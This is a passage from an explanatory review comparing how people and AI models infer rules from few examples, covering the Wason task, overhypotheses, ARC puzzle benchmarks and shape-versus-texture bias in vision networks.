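Hypothesis search failed mainly because GPT-4o often didn't think of the correct rule, but it could implement the rules well enough. At least one of the 64 proposals matched the true rule on only 46% of trials. This average includes early trials with few or no examples, when no learner could have known the rule. Condensing the proposals then lost about a quarter of the correct ones. When a correct rule survived, the resulting programs solved the test item 96% of the time. Even with revision, only 4.3% of incorrect hypotheses led to a program that fitted all the examples.

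It also found many right answers through wrong rules. Each trial had only one test item, and another language model judged that 45% of the programs that passed it did not match the true rule. Parab and colleagues' breakdown of the 5,500 trials shows that in about a quarter of the successful ones, no program had fitted all the examples already seen. This could happen because a trial counted as a success if any of the equally good programs produced the right list. People may also have guessed some lists correctly without knowing the rule, but the study has no comparable figure for them.

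Hypothesis search did well on many functions that people found easy but failed badly on a few that people could learn. The direct version missed more of the easy ones. Hypothesis search solved more functions at least once than people did, but people were more reliable on the functions they had solved. One correct output from such a system is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than one from a colleague. Parab and colleagues compared the difficulty of functions rather than individual wrong answers, so a person and GPT-4o could fail on the same function while making quite different mistakes.

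### Testing one's own guess

A learner that chooses its own examples can also go wrong by testing only those that fit its guess. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each one fitted. Many people think of something like "even numbers going up by two" and try 8, 10, 12, which fits. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A triple such as 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess. Only six people announced the correct rule at their first attempt, and 21 found it eventually.

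*Confirmation bias* is the preference for evidence that supports one's own guess. Wason measured it by dividing the number of tests that contradicted a person's current guess by the number that agreed with it. The six people whose first answer was right averaged 1.79, and the others averaged 0.24.

Testing an example that fits your guess can still prove the guess wrong, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. Suppose the rule is "powers of two" and you guess "even numbers". Testing 6 refutes your guess, because 6 is even but isn't a power of two. This can happen when the true rule is narrower than the guess. When the true rule is broader, as in Wason's experiment, examples that fit the guess mislead.

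In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the experiment for language models. They compared eleven configurations, some of which were the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each played 80 games of up to 45 turns, stating a guess before every test. The starting triple always fitted the target rule and at least three others. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest and strongest model in the study.

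The ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every configuration mostly chose tests that agreed with its guess. All were less than half the ratio for Wason's six immediate solvers, and three were below the ratio for his other participants. The models share the human tendency, but the numbers don't show whether they have it more strongly, because the procedures differed. Wason used one starting triple and one very broad rule, and his participants announced a rule only when they chose to. The models had to state a rule every turn and counted as successful if any guess was right.

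Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often, but a higher ratio doesn't explain why reasoning helped. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One tells the learner to pick a property of the last triple and construct a triple with the opposite property. The other tells the learner to find two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX excludes. A triple that breaks the guessed rule for DAX is then an example of MED rather than just a "no".

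The success rate of the six reasoning configurations rose from 42% to 56%, averaged over both instructions. The five configurations without reasoning improved only slightly with "opposites", from 19% to 25%, and fell to 13% with the two-rule version. Less confirmation bias probably explains some of the gains, since the ratio usually rose too. It can't explain all of them, because QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59% with "opposites" while its ratio hardly changed.

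Training can also reduce this tendency. After fine-tuning on tests it had proposed under the "opposites" instruction, Qwen3-8B did better without the instruction. It also improved at working out which objects switch on a machine, and at correcting its own wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. Without such an instruction or training, a model asked to check a person's hunch may propose more tests of the kind the person would have chosen anyway.

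### Learning which features matter

Children face the problem of 2 and 8 every time they hear a new word. Someone who points at a smooth green object and calls it a "zull" could be naming its shape, its colour or its texture. Two- and three-year-olds usually extend such a name to other objects of the same shape. They seem to have learned that things with the same name tend to share a shape, which is more general than knowing that balls are round and blocks are square. This is an example of what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an *overhypothesis*, a generalisation about what sort of rule to expect.

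Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum described in 2007 how a Bayesian learner could acquire one. Each category has its own mixture of shapes, and a number α, which the learner estimates from all the categories it has met, describes how mixed categories usually are. If α is close to 0, nearly every category has a single shape. If β is how common a shape is overall, then after one example with that shape, the probability that the next member of the category also has it is

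(1 + αβ) / (1 + α)

With ten equally common shapes, β is 0.1. An α of 0.005 then gives a probability of over 99%, and an α of 10 gives 18%. One example is therefore enough for the learner with the low α, who expects uniform categories, but barely helps the learner with the high α.

Children can learn this expectation from experience. In 2002 Smith and colleagues spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds the names of categories defined by shape. Afterwards, the children also used shape to extend names to new objects.

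Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, asked whether predicting the next word is enough to learn the same thing. He trained tiny language models, with 3.4 million to 25.6 million parameters, from scratch on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which "mundi" names a shape. Blickets always had that shape but varied in colour and texture, and 31 other nouns followed the same pattern. The models always chose the right shape for nouns from training, but for new nouns they chose between two shapes at chance, with 51% to 52% correct.

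Cacioli concludes that the models retrieved examples without forming an overhypothesis. But his main test gave no example of the new noun. An overhypothesis doesn't supply the shape of what a new noun refers to, so a child with a perfect shape bias who has never seen a zull would also score 50%.

A smaller follow-up tested the question more directly. When first given a sentence describing a zull, the models ranked its shape higher, at an average position of 4.28 instead of 5.65. They ranked that shape almost as high, at 4.33, when asked about a different new noun, so they had not connected it with zulls in particular. This may be because they couldn't tell the new nouns apart. Training had never adjusted the models' internal representations of these words, and Cacioli found the representations nearly indistinguishable. The result therefore doesn't show what the models had learned about categories.

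Cacioli's best evidence that the models learned something shallow comes from sentences in which texture, not shape, was the stable feature. The models were 98% to 100% correct when the question kept the sentence pattern from training, but 14% to 24% correct when it contained only the noun, so they were relying on the pattern. He acknowledges that the repetitive sentences may have encouraged this.

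Results differ for pretrained models. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, tested models of 1 to 7 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Given four words from a category such as birds, prime numbers or positive personal qualities, the models raised the probability of other words in that category much more than that of words outside it.

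The researchers then looked at how the list changed the models' internal representation of its last word. They averaged the representations of the four words and searched for a single transformation that would turn this average into the observed change. A transformation that stretched some features and shrank others worked far better than one that kept their relative weights the same. It did as well as a more flexible method that could adapt to each list, and it also worked for categories that weren't used to fit it. The models appear to have learned a general weighting of the features that words in a list are likely to share. For instance, being a bird usually matters more than having a vowel as the second letter.

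This is close to an overhypothesis, although Lepori and colleagues don't test it as one. The categories were familiar, so the models may only have needed to recognise them. The order of the words also affected the internal changes considerably, and no account based on the words alone can explain that effect.

### Whether pretraining supplies human biases

People's ability to learn from a few examples was long used to argue that the mind works with symbols, meaning explicit elements and rules like those of logic or grammar. Models built from such rules could reproduce the ability, but neural networks couldn't. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that this conclusion no longer follows, because language models also learn new concepts and draw analogies from a few examples. In their view, a pretrained network has different inductive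 biases from one trained from scratch. Predicting varied text gives a network practice at learning, since it has to work out a new pattern in each passage from what came before.

Griffiths and colleagues use the string "1, 2 -> 3" to show how learners can generalise differently from the same example. A learner that thinks of the number line might continue with "3, 4 -> 5", and one that looks for shared characters with "3, 4 -> 3". Pretraining can move a network from one kind of answer to the other. They concede that there are still clear gaps between the inductive biases of networks and people. One sign is that language models train on trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million. Networks trained on that smaller amount are much less capable.

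Cacioli's result is consistent with this view, since his models had no pretraining and Griffiths and colleagues expect such networks to generalise poorly. But a small network can do better. Lake and colleagues trained a network of 30 million parameters, only slightly larger than Cacioli's biggest, on 100,000 artificial number games generated by Tenenbaum's model and then on people's answers to 178 example sets. Its predictions for new sets correlated with people's answers at 0.81, better than Tenenbaum's model. Training on the human answers alone gave a correlation of only 0.54. A network can evidently have biases much like people's, though in this case the researchers deliberately trained it to have them.

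*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of what ordinary pretraining does. It examines inferences such as "Leo is taller than Max and Max is taller than Owen, so Leo is taller than Owen". Forty people first learned an ordering of seven items. When asked about pairs from it, they did better the further apart the two items were, as if reading positions off a mental scale. When the items were new and their relations were shown on the screen, people did worse with distance, because each step of the deduction was another chance to make a mistake. Of 18 language models, 15 showed the same reversal when tested with facts such as countries' populations as the familiar ordering.

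The resemblance is striking, and nobody trained the language models to produce it. But the task supplies the relations and relies on a rule everyone already knows, so it concerns how people and models apply a rule, not which rule they infer from examples. The study also isn't independent support, because Ellie Pavlick co-wrote it as well as Lepori and colleagues' study and *Whither symbols*.

People and pretrained models resembled each other less when they had to infer the rule. GPT-4o came close to people's scores on lists only with an elaborate search, and often with programs that didn't implement the true rule. In the number game, o1-mini had the same mathematical rules available as people but responded quite differently to a single number. These results support Griffiths and colleagues' claim that pretraining gives networks useful biases for learning from a few examples, and also their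 concession that those biases don't yet match people's.

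## Rules inferred from grid puzzles and unfamiliar games

Someone who has never learned about powers of two can't infer that rule from 2 and 8, so the number game partly tests schooling. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to avoid this. The solver sees a few examples, usually three, of a hidden rule turning one coloured grid into another, and then has to draw the output for a new grid.

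### A worked puzzle

Suppose each grid contains three horizontal bars on a black background:

| | Bars in the input, from top to bottom | Bars in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue (2 cells), green (4 cells), red (2 cells) | green |
| Example 2 | yellow (1 cell), cyan (3 cells), blue (2 cells) | cyan |
| Test | red (4 cells), grey (2 cells), green (3 cells) | ? |

The intended rule is "remove the top and bottom objects", which leaves the grey bar in the test grid. "Keep the largest object" also fits both examples, but it leaves the red bar. The test grid is a cue conflict because size and position lead to different answers.

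Language models usually receive the grids as digits, with blue as 1, red as 2, green as 3, yellow as 4, grey as 5 and cyan as 8. A solver could therefore also use the rule "keep the colour with the highest number". This rule fits both examples and leaves the grey bar in the test, so the solver would get full marks without using any information about what was at the top or the bottom.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, list the knowledge the puzzles require, including the idea of an object, basic topology such as inside and outside, and elementary arithmetic. Psychologists call this *core knowledge*, and children typically acquire it before age four. The puzzles also depend on solvers preferring simple combinations of these ideas to complicated ones. A solver whose priors differ from these human-like ones can therefore fit every example and still get the test wrong.

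### How models caught up

According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%, using networks that kept training on each new puzzle's examples. Shortly afterwards, a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 76% on a different hidden set, and 88% with more computation. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

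The human scores available for comparison vary widely. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but the internet workers in *H-ARC* averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and renamed the original ARC-AGI-1. A typical puzzle takes people about five minutes in the new set, compared with 30 seconds in the original. The winning competition entry that year scored 24%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. It scored 54% at $31 per puzzle when Poetiq, an outside developer, ran it inside a *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it remembers, which tools it can use and how often it revises its work.

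The ARC Prize Foundation regards much of this as real progress in reasoning, but it also suspects that models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended this. In its written reasoning on one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are ARC's usual colours for those numbers, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or any colours.

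Beger and colleagues found signs of over-adaptation that support the suspicion. When they replaced ARC's digits with symbols such as ! and &, GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to about 15%. The model may have adapted to the digits, or it may have relied on rules about their order, which the symbols don't have. Unusual symbols could also be harder for it to process. The change would not have affected a person looking at coloured squares.

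### Right answers from unintended rules

The main experiment by Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "above and below" or "same and different". It has 160 puzzles with three test grids each, or 480 test items. When the grids were given as digits, o3 got 77.1% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 60.2%. People, who saw pictures, got 73%, so o3 scored at least as well as they did.

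However, the solvers sometimes wrote down different rules. One ConceptARC puzzle uses the rule from the worked example, "remove the top and bottom objects". One participant and Claude both stated that rule. Gemini's rule was to rank the shapes by size, use the colour numbers to break ties, and remove the first two, which fitted the examples but gave the wrong test grid. o3's was to remove all the smallest shapes, which didn't fit the examples.

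An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude found the least frequent colours, put them in numerical order and returned the second. This was the correct colour, though Claude's rule did not refer to the middle.

To see how often this happened, Beger and colleagues classified the rules o3 gave in a run where it could also write Python programs. It got 75.6% of the items right in that run. Their percentages work out to these numbers of items:

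| Rule that o3 stated | Right grid | Wrong grid |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 |
| Unintended, but fits the examples | 76 | 61 |
| Doesn't fit the examples | 23 | 42 |
| Unclear or missing | 0 | 3 |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or was not the one the puzzle's author intended. When its rule was the intended one, its grid was correct 96% of the time. When its rule fitted all the examples but was not the intended one, its grid was correct only about 55% of the time.

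The share of right answers that came with an unintended or incorrect rule was also about 27% for Gemini, but 19% for Claude and only 7% for people. The human figure is the least certain because the researchers couldn't classify 19% of the human rules. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's, but that is unlikely. Leaving them out gives 9%, so people probably did find the intended rules more often than the models, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

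The difference in input format is a more serious problem, because nobody has checked whether people would also use the numerical order of the colours if they saw them as digits. People's rules more often used words such as "object" and "shape", while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers. This difference could reflect how people and models think, or only what they were shown.

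When o3 received images and could use Python, 30% of its correct answers still rested on unintended or incorrect rules, so presenting the grids as digits can't fully explain why it uses such rules. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because o3 could use image-processing software to turn the picture back into cells.

In the same picture condition, grid accuracy understated the models' competence, whereas with digits it had overstated it. o3 drew the right grid for 29.2% of the items but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It found the intended rule on about 192 items but drew only 98 of those grids correctly. It misjudged grid sizes and sometimes put objects slightly out of place. Gemini drew the right grid for 5.8% of the items and stated the intended rule for 23.5%.

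Although o3 and people had similar average scores, o3 did better on puzzles that required counting (80% against 61%), and people did better on puzzles that required cleaning up a noisy picture (89% against 47%). Part of the reason is probably that a count often needs only one short row of cells, while a cleaned-up picture has to be reproduced in full. But models seemed to have trouble recognising whole objects too. In the clean-up puzzles, o3 sometimes recoloured each cell to match most of its neighbours, which removes isolated specks without identifying the object they obscure.

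The models used unintended rules most often when the concept involved depth. In puzzles about overlapping shapes, about 71% of the rules that fitted the examples were unintended. For instance, Claude identified the bottom shape in a pile as the one whose visible cells filled the smallest part of its bounding box. That rule works only when the covering shapes hide a lot of the bottom one.

Such rules fit the examples, so Beger and colleagues don't call them wrong. Newer models may score differently, but we can infer just as little about their rules from a correct grid.

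### Ten test grids for each puzzle

ConceptARC has three test grids per puzzle, which leaves some room for lucky guesses. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that can produce as many grids as needed for each puzzle. The program builds a puzzle from a layout, a selector and an action. For example, the layout might be a hollow rectangle with dots around and inside it, the selector "everything inside the rectangle", and the action "turn it green".

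The resulting dataset, ConceptARC-100, contains 1,600 new puzzles, a hundred for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. Mondorf and colleagues tested *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%.

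A solver that either knew a puzzle's rule perfectly or failed completely would get all ten grids right in about 63% of the puzzles. A solver with the same chance of success on every grid in every puzzle would do so in about 1%. Qwen3.5-27B falls between these extremes and seems to have learned something about most of the puzzles without reliably knowing the rule. The scores don't distinguish failures caused by a partial rule from slips in drawing, because the researchers scored grids, not stated rules.

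To check that the puzzles were solvable, the researchers reviewed each one by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. In 69% of the puzzles, at least one of the models got each of the ten grids right. But the main results include no human solvers. One annotator identified the intended concept for 96.75% of the puzzles, which is easier than drawing the answers. The study is therefore good evidence of how inconsistent these models are, but it doesn't directly test whether people are more consistent.

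A network with only 18 million parameters, trained solely on these puzzles, scored 17.6% after three examples of each puzzle and 77.4% after 24. With 24 examples, it got all ten grids right in 58.3% of the puzzles, a higher share than any of the large models managed with three. The extra examples presumably ruled out many of the unintended rules that three examples had left possible.

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B just after it had processed the third example. They measured how often two puzzles of the same kind produced more similar activity than two of different kinds (chance would be 50%). Around the layer where this grouping was strongest, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles that shared an action, such as moving or recolouring, but 64.5% for puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept. Two puzzles about "inside and outside" thus tended to produce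 less similar activity if one required recolouring and the other required removal.

The figure for actions fell only to 71.6% when the puzzles were matched for visual similarity, so appearance alone doesn't explain the grouping. It is less clear whether people would group the puzzles differently, because nobody asked them to sort the same ones. They might also put all the recolouring puzzles together, and several of the 16 concepts, such as "copy" and "count", are themselves actions. The measurements also don't show that the model uses this grouping to find its answers.

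### How people solve the puzzles

Accuracy figures show little about how people arrive at a rule. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, recorded every change that 260 people made while working on up to 75 puzzles from ARC's public training set. With up to three attempts at each puzzle, the 40 people who took part under supervision solved 89.5% and the 220 who took part online solved 80.1%.

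People mostly settled on a rule before they started drawing. In the online group, they looked at harder puzzles for longer before making their first change (a correlation of 0.69 between looking time and difficulty), but how directly they then reached their answer was unrelated to difficulty. Puzzles were hard because of the rule, especially one with several parts or conditions, and not because of grid size or the number of colours.

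One of the more difficult kinds of puzzle has a rule such as "if a connected group of same-coloured cells has fewer than three cells, recolour it green". A solver needs to see groups as objects, count their cells and apply a condition. Practice on other puzzles didn't help people find such rules. As the session went on, they started drawing sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly. They were getting used to the task, or tired, without getting better at inferring rules.

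The most useful finding for comparisons with AI is that people often gave exactly the same wrong answers. In a puzzle that asked people to complete a rotational pattern, 54 gave the correct output on their first attempt, but more gave one of three popular wrong ones. Some of them went straight to the wrong answer, while others started over before reaching it. Ahn and colleagues think such errors may come from inductive biases that people share.

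A model that gave the most common wrong answer to the rotational puzzle might therefore resemble people more than one that solved it. Ahn and colleagues didn't test any models, but they have released their data, so others could compare a model's answers with the whole spread of human answers.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle's author chooses the examples, but in ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the solver has to produce them. The solver sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a handful of possible actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. There are no instructions, so the solver has to find out what the actions do and how to win by trying things. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

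The foundation measures *action efficiency*, meaning how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game. The score for a completed level is

(human actions / agent's actions)²

up to a cap a little above 100%. If people need 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 keeps 25% of the credit, and one that needs 100 keeps 1%. Thinking is free, so an agent can reason or run programs for as long as it likes between actions. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5.

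Squaring makes the score hard to read, because agents that have learned very different amounts about a game can score about the same. An agent that completes all five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25%. One that plays the first two levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%.

The foundation describes people as solving 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person may not complete them all. The human standard for the number of actions on each level is roughly the median among only the people who finished that level.

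At ARC-AGI-3's release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% (*Claude Opus 5*). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

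A later score comes from a much more restricted contest, in which entrants have nine hours on a single graphics processor and no internet access. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a score of 16.53 on the contest's hidden games with an open-weight model, compared with 1.21 for an earlier prize-winner. This is little evidence about the best models, but it shows how much the score depends on what the system has to work with.

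### The model and its harness

Both September scores came from the same model on the same day, so the 37-point difference came from the harness and not from anything Astra had learned. Every frame has 4,096 cells, so the record of a long game soon outgrows what a model can process at once. A model that no longer has a record of what a key did must try it again, and each repeated test lowers the score. The lower September score may therefore reflect poor memory as well as poor inference.

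Whether the higher score is fairer depends on what one wants to know. People remember earlier moves without help, so better memory management arguably removes an irrelevant handicap. But a harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the games. The foundation found this in early tests, where a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. Results from a harness that helps with any long task reveal more about the model than results from one that helps only with familiar games. Someone deciding how far to rely on a system needs the score for the model and harness they will use.

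Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness that has the model write its current theory of the game as a program. The program has to reproduce everything that has happened so far, and any mismatch is a reason to revise it. The model then searches for a plan inside the program, where mistakes have no consequences, and carries the plan out in the real game. If an action has an unexpected result, the system drops the rest of the plan.

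On the 25 public games, this raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness to 99.2%. With the older Claude Opus 4.8, the full system scored 72.9% on the ten longest games. Its score fell to 58.8% when it wrote the theory in prose instead of code, and to 52.4% when it continued with plans after a failed prediction.

One of those failures is a small example of inferring an unintended rule. In a game with refuelling stations, the agent assumed that a station could be used repeatedly, but each worked only once. Without the check on its predictions, the agent continued for 42 actions after the first unexpected result, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

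A capable model may need less of this support. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared agents that had to keep a tested program with agents that only had to keep a written description. At its maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level with the written description alone, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The agent with the program still scored higher and also completed every level at a lower reasoning effort. Both studies used public games, which ARC Prize Foundation made easier than its private ones, and Rodionov notes that the newest model he tested was released after the games. Neither result shows how the same system would do on games that nobody outside the foundation has seen.

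Whether a model receives the grid as numbers or as an image may also matter. When Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game as numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. With an image it needed 12 to 24, close to the human figure of about 10. On ConceptARC, by contrast, models did far better with digits than with pictures. The game's larger grid might explain the difference, but Banwait ran the comparison only once, so the evidence is weak.

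### Equal efficiency and different rules

An agent that wins a game in about as few actions as people do has learned enough about it to win without blind trial and error. If it had learned a rule that worked only on the first level, it would probably have needed more actions on later ones. In that respect, a whole game is better evidence of generalisation than a single test grid.

But the score depends only on the number of actions, so two players can get the same score by following different rules. Both might finish a level in 20 moves, one having worked out that keys open doors of the same colour and the other having noticed that the nearest key always opened the nearest door. They will act differently on a level where the nearest key is the wrong colour. An agent can also use fewer actions because it has abilities that people lack. Claude Fable 5 in Zeng and colleagues' harness needed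 57% of the human total, but it could replay the whole history exactly and search through many possible plans before moving. Its efficiency is therefore weak evidence that it understood the game as people do.

An AI agent can win a level of a game without learning its rule. Rodionov describes an analysis by ARC Prize of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some agents noticed what an action did in one place but didn't work out the correct general rule. Others treated the game as a familiar one, or completed an early level without learning anything that helped them with the next.

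A level where the wrong key is closer than the right one would create a cue conflict, and each player's first moves would show which rule they had learned. An agent might choose the same key as most people but take twice as many actions to finish the level. It would then lose three quarters of the credit, even though it had generalised the same way they did.

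## Recognising objects by shape, texture and shortcuts

In ordinary photographs, cat-shaped things have fur and elephant-shaped things have wrinkled grey skin. A network that learns to name objects from such photographs can rely on shape, texture or both, because each of these rules fits its examples. Relying on texture can then become a *shortcut*, an unintended rule that works on the examples but not in general. People go mostly by shape, so they and the network may disagree when a familiar shape has the wrong texture.

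### A cat with an elephant's skin

The picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, which Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues published in 2018. They showed such cue conflicts to people and to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They then counted the answers that matched one of the two cues:

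shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape bias was about 96%, while ResNet-50's was about 22%, so it usually followed the texture. The researchers also trained a network with the same architecture on copies of the photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the label. This network's shape bias was about 81%, so much of the original network's preference for texture must have come from its training pictures.

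A network that responds to shape might detect local features, such as an ear or a paw, without registering how they fit together. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested the effects of local features and global shape separately. When they disrupted the global shape of objects but kept the local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the contours locally but kept the global shape, people had no difficulty recognising the objects, but the networks failed.

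Baker and Elder (2022) found the same insensitivity with rearranged animal silhouettes in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*. Making the networks' training and architecture more brain-like didn't remove it. They speculated that networks would have to learn a wider range of tasks than naming objects to overcome it.

A further weakness of the shape-bias formula is that it can give the same score to a learner that recognises both cues well and one that recognises both badly. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports tests using three-dimensional models of objects covered with the textures of other objects. When only the outer contour conveyed the shape, five leading networks classified 35% of the images correctly by shape and 27% by texture, for a texture bias of 44%. People got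 87% right by shape and 56% by texture. The same calculation gives 39% for people, so the ratio would make people and networks look almost alike, even though people recognised the shapes far more often.

The researchers told people which cue to use but read the networks' answers from the probabilities assigned to each cue, so that 39% isn't a true measure of preference. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* argues that this difference in method can't explain people's advantage, because people were more accurate with shape alone than the networks were with shape and texture combined.

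*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests how well models recognise overall shape without comparing shape against texture. Each test has two pictures made from the same pieces in different arrangements, and a model must name both objects, which it can't do from the pieces alone. Results varied widely between models. Some of those trained without labels or on images paired with text did best, so it is too broad to say that neural networks ignore global shape.

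### Silhouettes filled with crosses

A much larger comparison appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks, according to the news agency dpa-AFX in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes and some patches of texture, such as fur with no outline. Others consisted of many small objects packed together, which kept the inner details but not the usual outline.

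None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of success across all these conditions. When the silhouette was the only clue, every network did worse than people.

In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the cat or the butterfly, but most of the networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen" or "chain mail", which describe the filling quite well. As with the elephant-skinned cat, the networks relied on texture, while people relied on shape.

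The networks differed in design and training. Those trained on images with accompanying text had overall success rates closer to people's than conventional image-recognition networks did, but they lost this advantage when the global shape was disrupted or shown in isolation. According to Deutschlandfunk (2026), he concluded that today's image-recognition models are much less human-like than people often assume. Neither news report mentions any multimodal assistant (a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, that also accepts images), so the finding is weak evidence about how one would handle the crosses.

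### Joining up broken outlines

People can also recognise an object when most of its outline is missing. Vision scientists call the ability to join the remaining fragments *contour integration*. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested it in 50 people and 1,038 networks. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 12 categories, such as bananas or shovels. Half saw outlines made of short line segments, which show the contour's direction, and half saw outlines made of dots, which don't.

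People and most of the networks did almost perfectly on the full-colour pictures. With fragments, their results diverged. The curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to their data give roughly these accuracies, where guessing would give 8%:

| Share of fragments shown | People | Networks without practice | Networks with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
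| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

"Practice" means the researchers fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal features, using 120 fragmented pictures of the tested categories at each level. People had only 24 warm-up trials, with objects from other categories, so the networks in the last column had more help than people did. Even so, extra fragments helped the networks much less than they helped people.

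A few models did far better than the average. OpenAI's GPT-4o, tested separately from the 1,038 networks, did almost as well as people without any practice pictures. Among the networks, the number of training images was the best predictor of success, with a correlation of 0.81, or about two thirds of the variation. Only networks trained on around five billion images began to approach people. People did better when the fragments were line segments instead of dots, and this advantage was larger in networks trained on more images. This suggests that those networks were better at joining the fragments and weren't just detecting more of them.

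A conference abstract by the same researchers, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to the networks. They report the same numbers of people and networks as in the earlier paper, but state that all the networks did far worse than people on fragmented pictures. They also describe the networks' contour integration as seemingly independent of their general ability to recognise objects. The first statement is compatible with GPT-4o's result because GPT-4o wasn't one of the 1,038 networks. The second is harder to reconcile with the earlier paper, where networks that gained more from line segments also did better on the fragmented pictures and coped better with distorted photographs.

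### Which wrong answers they give

How often a network fails on degraded pictures doesn't show a colleague what it will mistake them for. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) examined which objects people and networks mistook for which others. It reanalysed about 83,000 human answers, along with answers from networks, to pictures from 16 categories with twelve kinds of distortion, including noise, low contrast and rotation.

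If a learner calls 10% of dogs "cat" but only 4% of cats "dog", the two error rates differ by six percentage points. Caglar and colleagues calculated this difference for every pair of categories. People showed a difference in 71% of pairs (the *breadth*), and it averaged 4.2 points across those pairs (the *strength*). The networks showed a difference in fewer pairs, 54%, but it averaged 14.1 points.

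People's mistakes were therefore spread over many pairs, while a network tended to put many objects into a few categories. Those categories also changed more from one distortion to another than people's most common wrong answers did. Someone who has learned a network's typical mistake in noisy pictures may not be able to predict its mistakes in rotated ones.

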